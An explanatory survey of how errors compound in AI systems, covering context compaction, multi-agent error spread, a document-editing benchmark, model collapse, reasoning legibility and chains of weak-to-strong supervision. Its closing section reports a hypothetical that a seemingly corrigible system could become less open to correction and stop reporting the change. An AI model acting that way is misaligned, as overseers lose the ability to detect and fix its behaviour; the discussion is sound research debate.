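*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes compaction, the replacement of an agent's history with a summary, as

Sₜ = C(Sₜ₋₁, Δₜ),

where Sₜ is the new summary, Sₜ₋₁ is the previous one, Δₜ is what has happened since, and C is the summarising step. This is a rewriting chain with new material added each time. A detail from the first hour of work has to survive every later summary to stay in front of the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the full history may still be in storage, but the model no longer works from it.

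How much this matters depends on the task. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses the example of an agent that records coin tosses in a summary of limited length. If the agent may later need the result of any particular toss, it must eventually fail, because the summary can't hold them all. But if it needs only the number of heads, it can keep a running count. The paper concludes that agents can complete long tasks without keeping their whole history in context, since they can look up some details when needed.

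*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to look up details it doesn't know it has lost. A summary also restates the work in different words, which can change how certain a claim seems. In the tax example, a guess that the price rise drove customers away could appear in the summary as a finding.

Summaries lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had given agents in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries of the sessions kept 81% of them according to one AI judge and about 75% according to another. They dropped rules about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can tell from half-finished code that the user wants a login page, but the code may not show that the user said to leave the live database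 alone.

In the experiments on context compression, summarising hurt agents' performance even though they could repeat earlier queries to recover what they had seen, so missing facts do not fully explain the harm. Deleting the oldest history worked about as well as summarising at moderate context limits. Summaries may give agents a distorted picture of their progress, but the experiments do not fully separate this effect from lost information or poor use of the summary.

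### How errors spread between agents

When several agents work together, each message can pass on an error, but each recipient also has a chance to correct it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this as an infection. Let β be the rate at which an agent adopts an error from another agent, δ the rate at which agents correct it, and ρ(A) a measure of how connected the group is. An error initially spreads if

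βρ(A) > δ.

If every agent reads every other agent's messages, ρ(A) is the number of other agents. Suppose β is 10% and δ is 25%. In a group of three agents, the error is multiplied by 1 − 0.25 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.95 each round, so it shrinks. Adding a fourth agent raises the factor to 1.05, so the error grows. This factor plays the same role as *a* in the equation for inherited errors.

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of decline in debates between three copies of Llama-3.1-70B. Each copy had a different expert role, and together they discussed a problem for seven turns. In one example, a copy made a logical error and the others accepted it. The researchers counted a debate as drifting if its answer got worse at any point, which happened in 6.6% of debates on a test of multi-step reasoning and 88.6% of those on a paraphrasing task. Between 8.5% and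 45.4% of the drifting debates recovered, depending on the task.

The highest figures probably overstate the damage. For paraphrasing, translation and summarising, Becker and colleagues scored answers by their resemblance to a reference text, so harmless changes of wording could count as drift. On multiple-choice questions, drift meant switching from a right answer to a wrong one, but other debates corrected wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 8.7% of answers were worse after seven turns than after one, and 8.1% were better. The agents first agreed within two turns in 99% of cases, so most of the discussion was probably unnecessary.

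*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that, in longer chains of agents, text that had drifted further contained more false claims. This does not establish that drift caused the false claims, because adding a false claim is itself a form of drift.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent group across 260 configurations. By its measure, groups of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with a central coordinator. Independent agents' mistakes go into the combined result unchecked, whereas a coordinator can catch some of them first. These agents exchange no messages, so the higher figure can't come from agents misleading one another. Both factors come from records of the agents' work and are not comparable with the amplification factor Li and colleagues calculated from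 a model's internals.

A group of agents that amplifies errors more doesn't always do worse than a single agent. The largest gain over a single agent was 81%, by a group with a coordinator on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts. The largest loss was 70%, by independent agents on a planning task, where each step constrains the next. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent on that task.

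Agents in a team may also check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. They had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

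The teams' programs usually caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

Much of the difference on the sepsis task seems to come from how teams checked and fixed their work. They ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did notice. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker on the news task. The model that labelled the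 behaviours also knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels.

A team can therefore produce a fragile result without anyone passing on a false statement. Each coder's part may work as specified while nobody tests the whole system. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's parts reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. On the news task, even this closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

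## Whether long work decays slowly or breaks suddenly

A system doing long work could introduce many small inconsistencies that together make the result unreliable. Or it could do nearly everything correctly and then make one mistake that ruins the result. Average quality over many runs could fall along the same smooth curve in either case, so telling the two apart requires following individual runs.

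Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, did this for document editing. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, simulates a person who gives an AI system one editing job after another without checking the results. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including recipes, subtitles, sheet music, crystallography files and Python code.

### Testing an edit by reversing it

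Grading a long series of edits takes a lot of work, because someone has to determine what the document should look like after each edit. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by using edits that a model can reverse. For example, one of its documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

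Each round trip like this takes two interactions, and the main experiment chains ten of them, each starting from the document the last one produced. Other edits to the ledger include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the entries by who received the money. Laban told VentureBeat that the models don't know whether they are on a forward or a backward step.

The reconstruction score after k interactions is

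RS@k = sim(s, ŝ),

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k interactions, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 100%. For each of the 52 domains, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot. General measures of similarity were a poor substitute. On the harder comparisons, even GPT 5.4 acting as a judge explained less than a quarter of the variation in these scores.

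The documents are real and fairly short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need.

### A few large failures cause most of the loss

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 19 models, at 80.9% after 20 interactions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, while the average model lost about half of the content. The exception was Python, which 17 of the 19 models returned essentially intact.

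Average scores fell smoothly, but scores in most individual runs did not. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the drops in score, depending on the model. If GPT 5.4's losses had been spread evenly, each round trip would have lowered its score by about three points, and none would have counted as critical.

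| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure | Points lost to critical failures | Points lost to smaller drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% | 37.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% | 51.0 | 3.9 |
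| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% | 89.6 | 4.1 |

The points lost are averages over all of a model's runs. They add up to more than the overall loss because scores sometimes rose again.

Each of the 19 models lost between 3 and 8 points per run to smaller drops, and better models had no clear advantage, partly because a weak model soon has few points left to lose gradually. The best model lost 19 points to critical failures and the worst lost 94, so these failures account for nearly all of the difference between models. Better models have them later and less often. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure, compared with 77% of GPT 4o's.

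Few of GPT 5.4's runs were therefore close to its average of 71.5%. About 45% of the runs had no critical failure, and the rest lost an average of 48 points to such failures. If smaller losses were about equal in both groups, the runs without a critical failure kept roughly 94% of the content and the others roughly 46%, before any later recovery.

A good early score is also weak evidence of how well the rest of the work will go. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. GPT 5 had slightly fewer critical failures than Kimi in the first round trip, but by the end more GPT 5 runs than Kimi runs had had at least one.

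These results are strong evidence against slow decay from one edit to the next, but they don't rule it out within an edit. The benchmark compares documents only after a full round trip, in which a model may write thousands of tokens. A critical failure could be one bad decision, such as leaving out a category when merging the ledger, or many small mistakes in a single rewrite. It could also be a small slip in an important place, like the extra 600 g of butter.

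The failures of better models may be harder to notice. Missing content caused 70% to 73% of the loss in the two weakest models but only 22% to 27% in the two Claude models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Altered amounts don't make a ledger visibly shorter the way a missing category does.

Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its entries, tended to do more damage than local changes to wording, but the correlations were very weak and come only from GPT 5.2. The number of different operations in an edit made a clearer difference. GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0% on edits that involved one kind of operation and 82.6% on edits that involved five.

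### Why the decline slows down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share of the remaining content in every later one, its final score would have been 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, instead of 71.5%. The share it kept rose to 96.8% in the fifth round trip and 99.2% in the tenth. All 19 models scored higher than the same calculation predicts.

One reason is that the edits repeat. Each document has only about seven on average, so the last few round trips mostly reuse earlier edits. A repeated edit often has less left to damage, since a model that dropped the notes from a ledger the first time has no notes to drop the second time. Laban and colleagues tested this by having models make the same edit in all ten round trips. GPT 5.4's score fell from 94.0% to 87.1%, while on the same documents it fell to 66.9% when the edits varied. A repeated edit seems to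 settle into a fairly stable cycle, as a chain of paraphrases does.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the share kept was already rising in the first few round trips, when almost every edit was new. Averaging over very different documents probably explains much of the rest, as with METR's mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose GPT 5.4 edited two thirds of the documents perfectly and kept 82.9% of each of the others in each round trip. Its average score would be 94.3% after one round trip and about 72% after ten, very close to the real figures. The true mixture must be messier, but the documents do differ greatly. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard for readiness, a final score of at least 98%, in only 11 of the 52 domains.

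Critical failures follow the same pattern. GPT 5.4 had one in 13.9% of its first round trips. Among runs that had avoided them for nine round trips, only about 4% had one in the tenth. If the rate had stayed at 13.9%, about 78% of runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth round trip, but 55% did.

The decline slows but does not stop. When the researchers extended the runs to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 and another 14 in the next 80, ending at 58.7%. It was still introducing new errors at that point, even though it had already made each edit several times.

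The slowing is also evidence against strong error amplification, although Laban and colleagues describe some effects as snowballing. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The effect of length therefore grew about fivefold, whereas it would have grown tenfold if every round trip had added the same loss.

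The evidence is mixed on whether the harm from unneeded files compounds. For GPT 5.4, the harm grew from 0.4 points after one round trip to 6.3 after ten, more than the 4 points it would have reached if each trip had added the same amount. For GPT 5.1, it only doubled, from 3.3 points to 6.5.

In the worst-scoring round trips, 8% of the steps were impossible to carry out as instructed because earlier mistakes had removed or corrupted the material the edit needed. Averages over many documents could hide more cases like this.

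### How far this applies to ordinary work

In the main experiment, a model had to write out the whole document again for each edit. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running Python code. The tools lowered the four models' final scores by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's by 3 points.

In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, simonw argued that reading and writing whole files is the same risky procedure with an extra step, and that commands to replace or insert a single passage, which the experiment did not include, are essential. This is a fair criticism of the test as a guide to modern editing agents. The models could have made targeted changes with Python, but GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for 10%. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write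 reliable programs for so many kinds of file, so they rewrite the whole file instead. Laban recommends tools built for one kind of document, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

The runs also had no review step. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and argues that commercial systems can reduce these losses by checking their work and using specialised tools, but it gives no measurements of how much this helps. If most of the loss comes from a few large failures, a check after every edit could prevent much of it, provided the check detects those failures. Checking only the first few edits would be much less useful, since a run can go well for a long time before it fails.

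Review can also make good work worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested Jev, a checker that can send an agent's work back for revision. On spreadsheet tasks, Jev raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60% to 66% but lowered the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol's from 88% to 81%. In one case, it rejected a spreadsheet over cells that Sol had left blank on purpose.

*RevGuard* (2026) proposes a narrower safeguard, in which an edit takes effect only if it satisfies a contract. The contract specifies what the agent may change, what must stay the same, and which version of the document the edit applies to. Under a suitable contract, an agent asked to sort a ledger could not also change the amounts.

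The benchmark uses only reversible edits, which makes it less like real work, and it is unclear whether this makes the scores too high or too low. The restriction excludes summarising, deleting and most changes of style, where meaning can be lost permanently. A model can also score well by making a poor edit that is easy to undo, and an AI judge found that models had completed 17% of the steps only partly. On the other hand, the benchmark's edits transform much of the document, while an office worker often asks for a change to a line or two. Twenty ordinary requests might do much less damage than twenty of the benchmark's edits.

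Scores rose in 16 months from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, the newest model in the study, which dates from March 2026. Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if that continues.

Later benchmarks still find problems with document editing, although they don't repeat the long chains of round trips. In *DocOps* (2026), agents often made edits that looked reasonable on their own but lost track of the document as a whole, for example by changing the order of slides or losing hidden sheets. Their most common failure was accepting a document that looked right without checking that it worked. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits. Some of that drop is expected from the arithmetic of pⁿ.

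### Where agents' failures begin

Agents' runs can also break suddenly in work other than document editing. Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs in which agents used websites, operating systems, databases or simulated robot arms. They made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. As tasks got longer, success rates usually held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply.

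The robot tasks had the steepest decline. The GPT-5 agent succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. If failures were independent, an agent that succeeds at one task 93% of the time would succeed at two in a row about 86% of the time. The fall to 41% suggests that combining tasks adds a new difficulty. In one example, the agent planned to pick up a second cube with a gripper that still held the first.

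This is the opposite of the pattern in DELEGATE-52, where models did better than compounding predicts. However, the two tests differ in that each document edit starts in a fresh session with complete instructions, while a longer agent task requires a longer plan. The robot results also come from a small sample. For the web and operating-system tests, the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a first run, so part of the later decline may come from tasks it had first solved by luck.

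To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge sort 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or doing things in the wrong order, were the largest category in all four domains, at 37% of failures on operating-system tasks, 75% on web tasks, 79% on database tasks and 95% on robot tasks. "History error accumulation", in which an early mistake persists and distorts later steps, made up 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks, apparently a single run, and none elsewhere.

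Inherited errors may still be common, because the labelling rule gave priority to the nearest cause at the point where a run went off course. If an agent makes a bad plan and builds twenty steps on it, the failure counts as a planning error, even though all twenty steps inherited the mistake. Wang and colleagues write that planning errors often come early and spread through later actions. The tax analysis would probably count as a misunderstood instruction, the category in which the paper puts its example of an undefined "churned user". The figures are therefore better evidence of where failures begin than of how much damage later steps add.

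The labels are also somewhat uncertain. On 40 failed runs, the judge agreed closely with one human expert, but two experts agreed less well with each other. The paper is also inconsistent about the models, naming GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in the text but GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one chart's caption.

Even the category for inherited errors covers more than one kind of failure. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping agent has to report the total of a cancelled order. It finds the correct total, $365.42, but keeps leaving the page to look at video games until it reaches the limit of 60 steps. It repeats the same mistake without drawing any further conclusions from it.

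## What happens when models learn from or are supervised by earlier models

When an agent damages a ledger, someone can restore the original file. A mistake is harder to undo once developers have trained a new model on text that contains it. It can also be harder to undo when an earlier model makes it while labeling or grading the work that a later model learns from. In both cases, each step in the chain is a generation of models.

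### Why rare items disappear first

Suppose a developer has a large collection of n sentences, and exactly one of them mentions a certain bell tower. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes n new sentences, and the developer trains the next model only on those. Each new sentence has a 1/n chance of mentioning the tower, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

After ten generations of this process, about 84% of the items that started with one mention are gone, compared with about 18% of those that started with ten and almost none of those that started with a hundred.

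*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the general formula: a word that makes up a share p of the text has a (1 − p)ᴹ chance of being missing from the next batch of M words. Biologists use the same model, called Wright–Fisher drift, for rare genes in a small population. The process isn't biased against the rare word, so its expected share stays the same. In the bell tower example, the 16% of single mentions that survive ten generations have grown to about six mentions each, which makes up for the ones that vanished.

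Riis proves these results for n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words and assign zero probability to anything absent from their training data. A modern language model assigns unseen phrases at least a small probability, so a lost phrase could reappear.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that training models indiscriminately on model-written text causes rare events to vanish and the models' behaviour to narrow. They called this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their work as describing an early stage, in which rare items are lost, and a late stage, in which a model's output has little variety left and no longer resembles the original data. Early collapse is probably more worrying, because the model still does well on common cases. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes an argument that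 languages with little training text would suffer earlier and more severely than others.

### Does keeping the real data solve the problem?

Shumailov's result depends heavily on whether developers keep the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse no longer occurred when developers added each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing that data.

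Riis's formulas show why this helps. If a fresh batch of M words makes up a share α of the new collection, it adds random variation of

α² · μ(1 − μ) / M

to the share μ of any rare item. With full replacement, α is 1 every time, so ten generations add about ten units of variation. If equal batches accumulate, the newest batch is half of the collection, then a third, then a quarter. The added variation is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds 0.65 units however many generations follow.

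This bound covers random losses but not habits that every model shares, such as making claims sound more certain when rewriting them. Suppose each model drops a tenth of the hedges in the text it learned from. The table shows how many of the original hedges would remain, as a share of the text.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 1,000 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the latest model's output | 35% | almost none |
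| Real data plus all earlier output | 81% | 52% |
| Half new real text, half the latest model's output | 91% | 91% |

Accumulation slows this loss a lot but doesn't stop it, because real text becomes an ever smaller share of the collection. A steady supply of new human writing prevents it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) likewise concludes that long-term stability may require fresh real data in each generation.

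The literature can seem contradictory because researchers use "collapse" for different things. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* is about error that grows without limit. Other researchers have proved "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, according to *Context Collapse*. The second kind of collapse can happen without the first. If one example in a thousand repeats the same mistake, collecting more data in the same proportions reduces the random error but not the error from that mistake, so the total error stops falling but doesn't grow.

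More recent work treats collapse as a matter of degree. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains, and how the size of the training set changes. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of rare cases will fall below a chosen level within a limited number of generations. It allows for models that lose coverage in one generation and regain it in the next.

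Developers can keep their old data, so the early view that models would inevitably ruin their successors was too pessimistic. The remaining risk is that unusual material slowly disappears and models come to share habits, which would be harder to notice than a model that writes nonsense.

### How selection changes what the next model learns

People and programs also choose which model outputs to publish. Riis calls this choice "selection" and finds that its effect depends on the standard they apply.

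In the model, a writer can look ahead several words and favour a word that leads to an acceptable continuation. If writers publish whatever they generate this way, the public text gradually loses its long-range structure. It settles into a state Riis calls shallow, where a model with a short context can reproduce every pattern in the text and looking ahead no longer helps. Some long-range structure survives if publication instead rewards quality, correctness or novelty, judged by a standard that requires structure a short-context model can't produce. For example, a test that rejects programs that open a file but never close it would preserve a pattern that might span hundreds of lines.

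Riis illustrates the theory with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. Over ten generations of unfiltered copying, with 120,000 tokens in each, rare word sequences vanished and the prose became more generic. A filter that favoured words the model could continue from, without checking the quality of the text, kept more of the two-word contexts usable but made the text more repetitive.

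Selection can also remove examples that later models need. Published proofs rarely include the failed attempts that led to them. This makes the proofs easier to imitate, but gives a new model fewer examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Tsui attributed models' failure to correct their own mistakes to a similar gap in their training examples.

Riis doesn't claim that current language models follow these equations, but the results suggest that filtering model output is worthwhile only if the filter tests what matters. A filter for clear, well-argued business reports would accept the churn analysis, and the next model might learn that a customer who hasn't logged in for 30 days has left.

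A strict filter also takes effort to apply. Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, proposes that AI could produce claims faster than institutions can check them. In this account, overloaded reviewers begin to judge work by its fluency and format, and the claims they let through become material for later models. Singh measures the strain on reviewers as

F = L / (A · Q),

where L is the load of recycled claims, A is the attention available, and Q is how well reviewers can tell good claims from bad.

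The paper, from an academic conference on AI and ethics, is a conceptual proposal and analyses no new data. Its main warning sign is incomplete because it compares the growth rates of claims and checking capacity but ignores their sizes. Suppose a journal receives 500 papers a month and can review 1,000. If monthly submissions grow by 20 each month and capacity by 10, the warning sign appears immediately, but the journal can keep up for another 50 months.

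### When training changes how a model uses words

Training can also change what a model's words mean. The game in which "push red" came to mean blue is an example of language drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes this as damage to a learned language's grammar or meaning when developers add reinforcement learning to ordinary language training. An early remedy was to keep going back to human language. The method in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts from a model trained on human text and alternates between practising the task and imitation. It was better than standard methods at both preserving grammar and solving the task.

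The problem has returned with reasoning models. Developers train many of them with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, so nothing directly rewards them for writing reasoning that people can follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[D(P ‖ π)],

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E averages over prompts. They prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does.

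They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning for better performance. This conclusion seems too strong. The reward is highest when the model is certain of the most likely answer, and D grows without limit as the model becomes certain, even if its reasoning is still exactly what a person would write. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers, but reply that on problems most people get wrong, human-like reasoning would lead to the wrong answer, so a model that wrote it and then answered correctly would have changed what the reasoning means. However, a model could also reason correctly in plain English in a way that few people would have thought of.

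Their experiment is better evidence about readability. They trained three small models on school maths problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and imitation in others. Then they gave three other models part of the written reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the answer was harder to guess after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

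Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its first answer, while Llama could solve about 8% and Gemma 3%. This explanation is plausible, but three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters can't establish it, since Qwen differs from the others in many ways. Sullivan and Koller also found that Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation did. If that holds for large models, even a near-copy of a model might judge its reasoning poorly.

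### How readable is the reasoning of current models?

Some of the text that models write while reasoning is clearly strange. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Their ordinary replies can also drift, though less severely. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge and is written in a style users call "Claudish".

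It is less clear how common unreadable reasoning is. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The reasoning of Claude models was more readable.

The result for R1 was largely due to a faulty setup. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and the share of responses that scored 7 or more fell from about 20% to zero. The model also answered slightly more questions correctly. In the original data, 71% of the least readable responses had led to wrong answers, so the gibberish probably came from a damaged model and was not an efficient private language. Jose accepted the criticism and said the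 original paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Sullivan and Koller nevertheless cite the original result to support their view.

Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it leaves out steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. For problems that all 12 had solved, they gave weaker models the beginning of the reasoning and measured how often those models reached the right answer from there. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness.

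However, Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and R1 was close behind it on both, so better reasoning doesn't have to be harder to follow. Kimi and R1 wrote much more than GPT-OSS-120B, so part of the trade-off may be between readability and the cost of generating longer text.

### Passing supervision up a chain

Readable reasoning matters partly because people may need weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method for building a chain of such systems, called iterated amplification. Many copies of a weak system work on parts of a problem, together forming a slower but more capable system. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with copies of the new model.

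Training each model to imitate a group of copies of the previous one can multiply failures as well as abilities. Suppose a group has ten copies, each copy independently fails 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the group's answer. The group then fails about 10% of the time. If the next model learns to fail that often, a group of ten copies of it fails about 63% of the time.

Christiano's answer was reliability amplification, in which three copies discuss each decision and vote, so that two good copies can outvote a bad one. If a copy fails with a small probability ε, at least two of the three fail with probability of about 3ε². Suppose each generation multiplies the failure rate by ten and then applies a vote. The new rate is about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below about 0.33%. A system that starts at 0.1% becomes more reliable with each generation, while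 one that starts at 1% becomes less reliable.

The calculation assumes that the copies' errors are uncorrelated and that good copies can recognise a good answer. Long plans are also difficult, because three copies may have three sensible plans that don't fit together. Christiano therefore thought the copies would have to agree on a shared plan, so that if one failed, the others could continue.

MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, published a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. The critic saw answers to individual problems, but no single concrete design in which they all worked together.

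### Small steps or one large leap?

Small failure rates can add up over a long chain of supervision. If each handover from one model to the next has a 95% chance of keeping the intended behaviour, and nothing repairs a failure, the chance that ten handovers in a row all keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 95% is an invented figure, and the true one probably depends on how much the two models differ.

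Whether a chain of models is a good idea depends on how fast the risk of failure falls as the gap between models shrinks. Suppose a single step from the weakest model to the strongest would fail half the time. If risk were proportional to the gap, each of ten equal steps would fail 5% of the time and the chain would succeed about 60% of the time, only a little better than the single step. If risk fell with the square of the gap, each step would fail 0.5% of the time and the chain would succeed about 95% of the time. Engels and colleagues (2025) study nested oversight, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one.

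Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test this kind of supervision by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Researchers hope the labels will bring out what the strong model already knows, rather than teach it to copy the weak model's mistakes. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the original work, Burns and colleagues (2023) improved a GPT-4-level model on several language tasks by supervising it with a GPT-2-level model. But in a test in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

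Bootstrapping, which Burns and colleagues also studied, replaces one large gap between teacher and student with a series of smaller ones. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested it on chess puzzles with Qwen3 models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, up to 14 billion parameters. In some runs, a small network used the teacher's internal state to estimate whether each label was correct, and kept only those it rated most trustworthy.

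| How the largest model learned | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Directly from the smallest model, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Through the chain, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| Directly from the smallest model, filtered | 44.1% |
| Through the chain, filtered | 48.2% |
| From the correct moves in the dataset | 40.0% |

Errors did not compound in this chain, even without the filter. Models in the filtered chain did better than models trained on the dataset's own answers, partly because those answers were not always the best moves. When the filter kept a move that the dataset marked as wrong, a chess engine often rated it stronger than the official answer. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students.

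This is encouraging, but the chain was short and the filter needed correct answers to learn from. The filter worked on new datasets of the same kind, such as different multiple-choice exams, but did worse when the type of task changed. People worry most about models doing work that nobody can reliably grade, and in that case there may be no suitable answers to train the filter on. The test also measured chess skill, whereas the handover example is about whether a model keeps behaving as its developers intended.

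### Would later models correct the drift?

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that behaviour might be easier to preserve than the handover example suggests. A corrigible system, in this broad sense, helps people notice and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. Even if such a system has a slightly distorted idea of what its overseers want, it can still work out that they would want the distortion reduced. When it helps build a successor, it therefore tries to build one that fits their wishes better than it does.

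If that is right, a range of imperfect starting points would lead towards acceptable behaviour, which Christiano called a broad basin of attraction. Successive systems would correct small errors, so each generation would multiply the distortion by a factor below 1.

Even modest correction would make a large difference. If a model that doesn't behave as intended has a 20% chance of being corrected at each handover, the tenth model has an 81% chance of behaving as intended, compared with 60% without correction. After 100 handovers, the chance is 80%, compared with less than 1% without correction.

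Christiano also argued that the basic requirement is easy to learn. A system doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. But he acknowledged that this argument is informal and won't completely convince everyone. He also conceded that corrigibility, like anything else a model learns, can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it can't be the only protection against such failures.

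There are two main objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, warned that a system which seems corrigible while it is weaker than people might behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons and would not be a rule for it to reconsider. The other objection is that nobody can measure corrigibility directly. If a system becomes slightly less open to correction but behaves the same in every test, its overseers cannot tell that anything needs correcting, and the system may no longer report the change.

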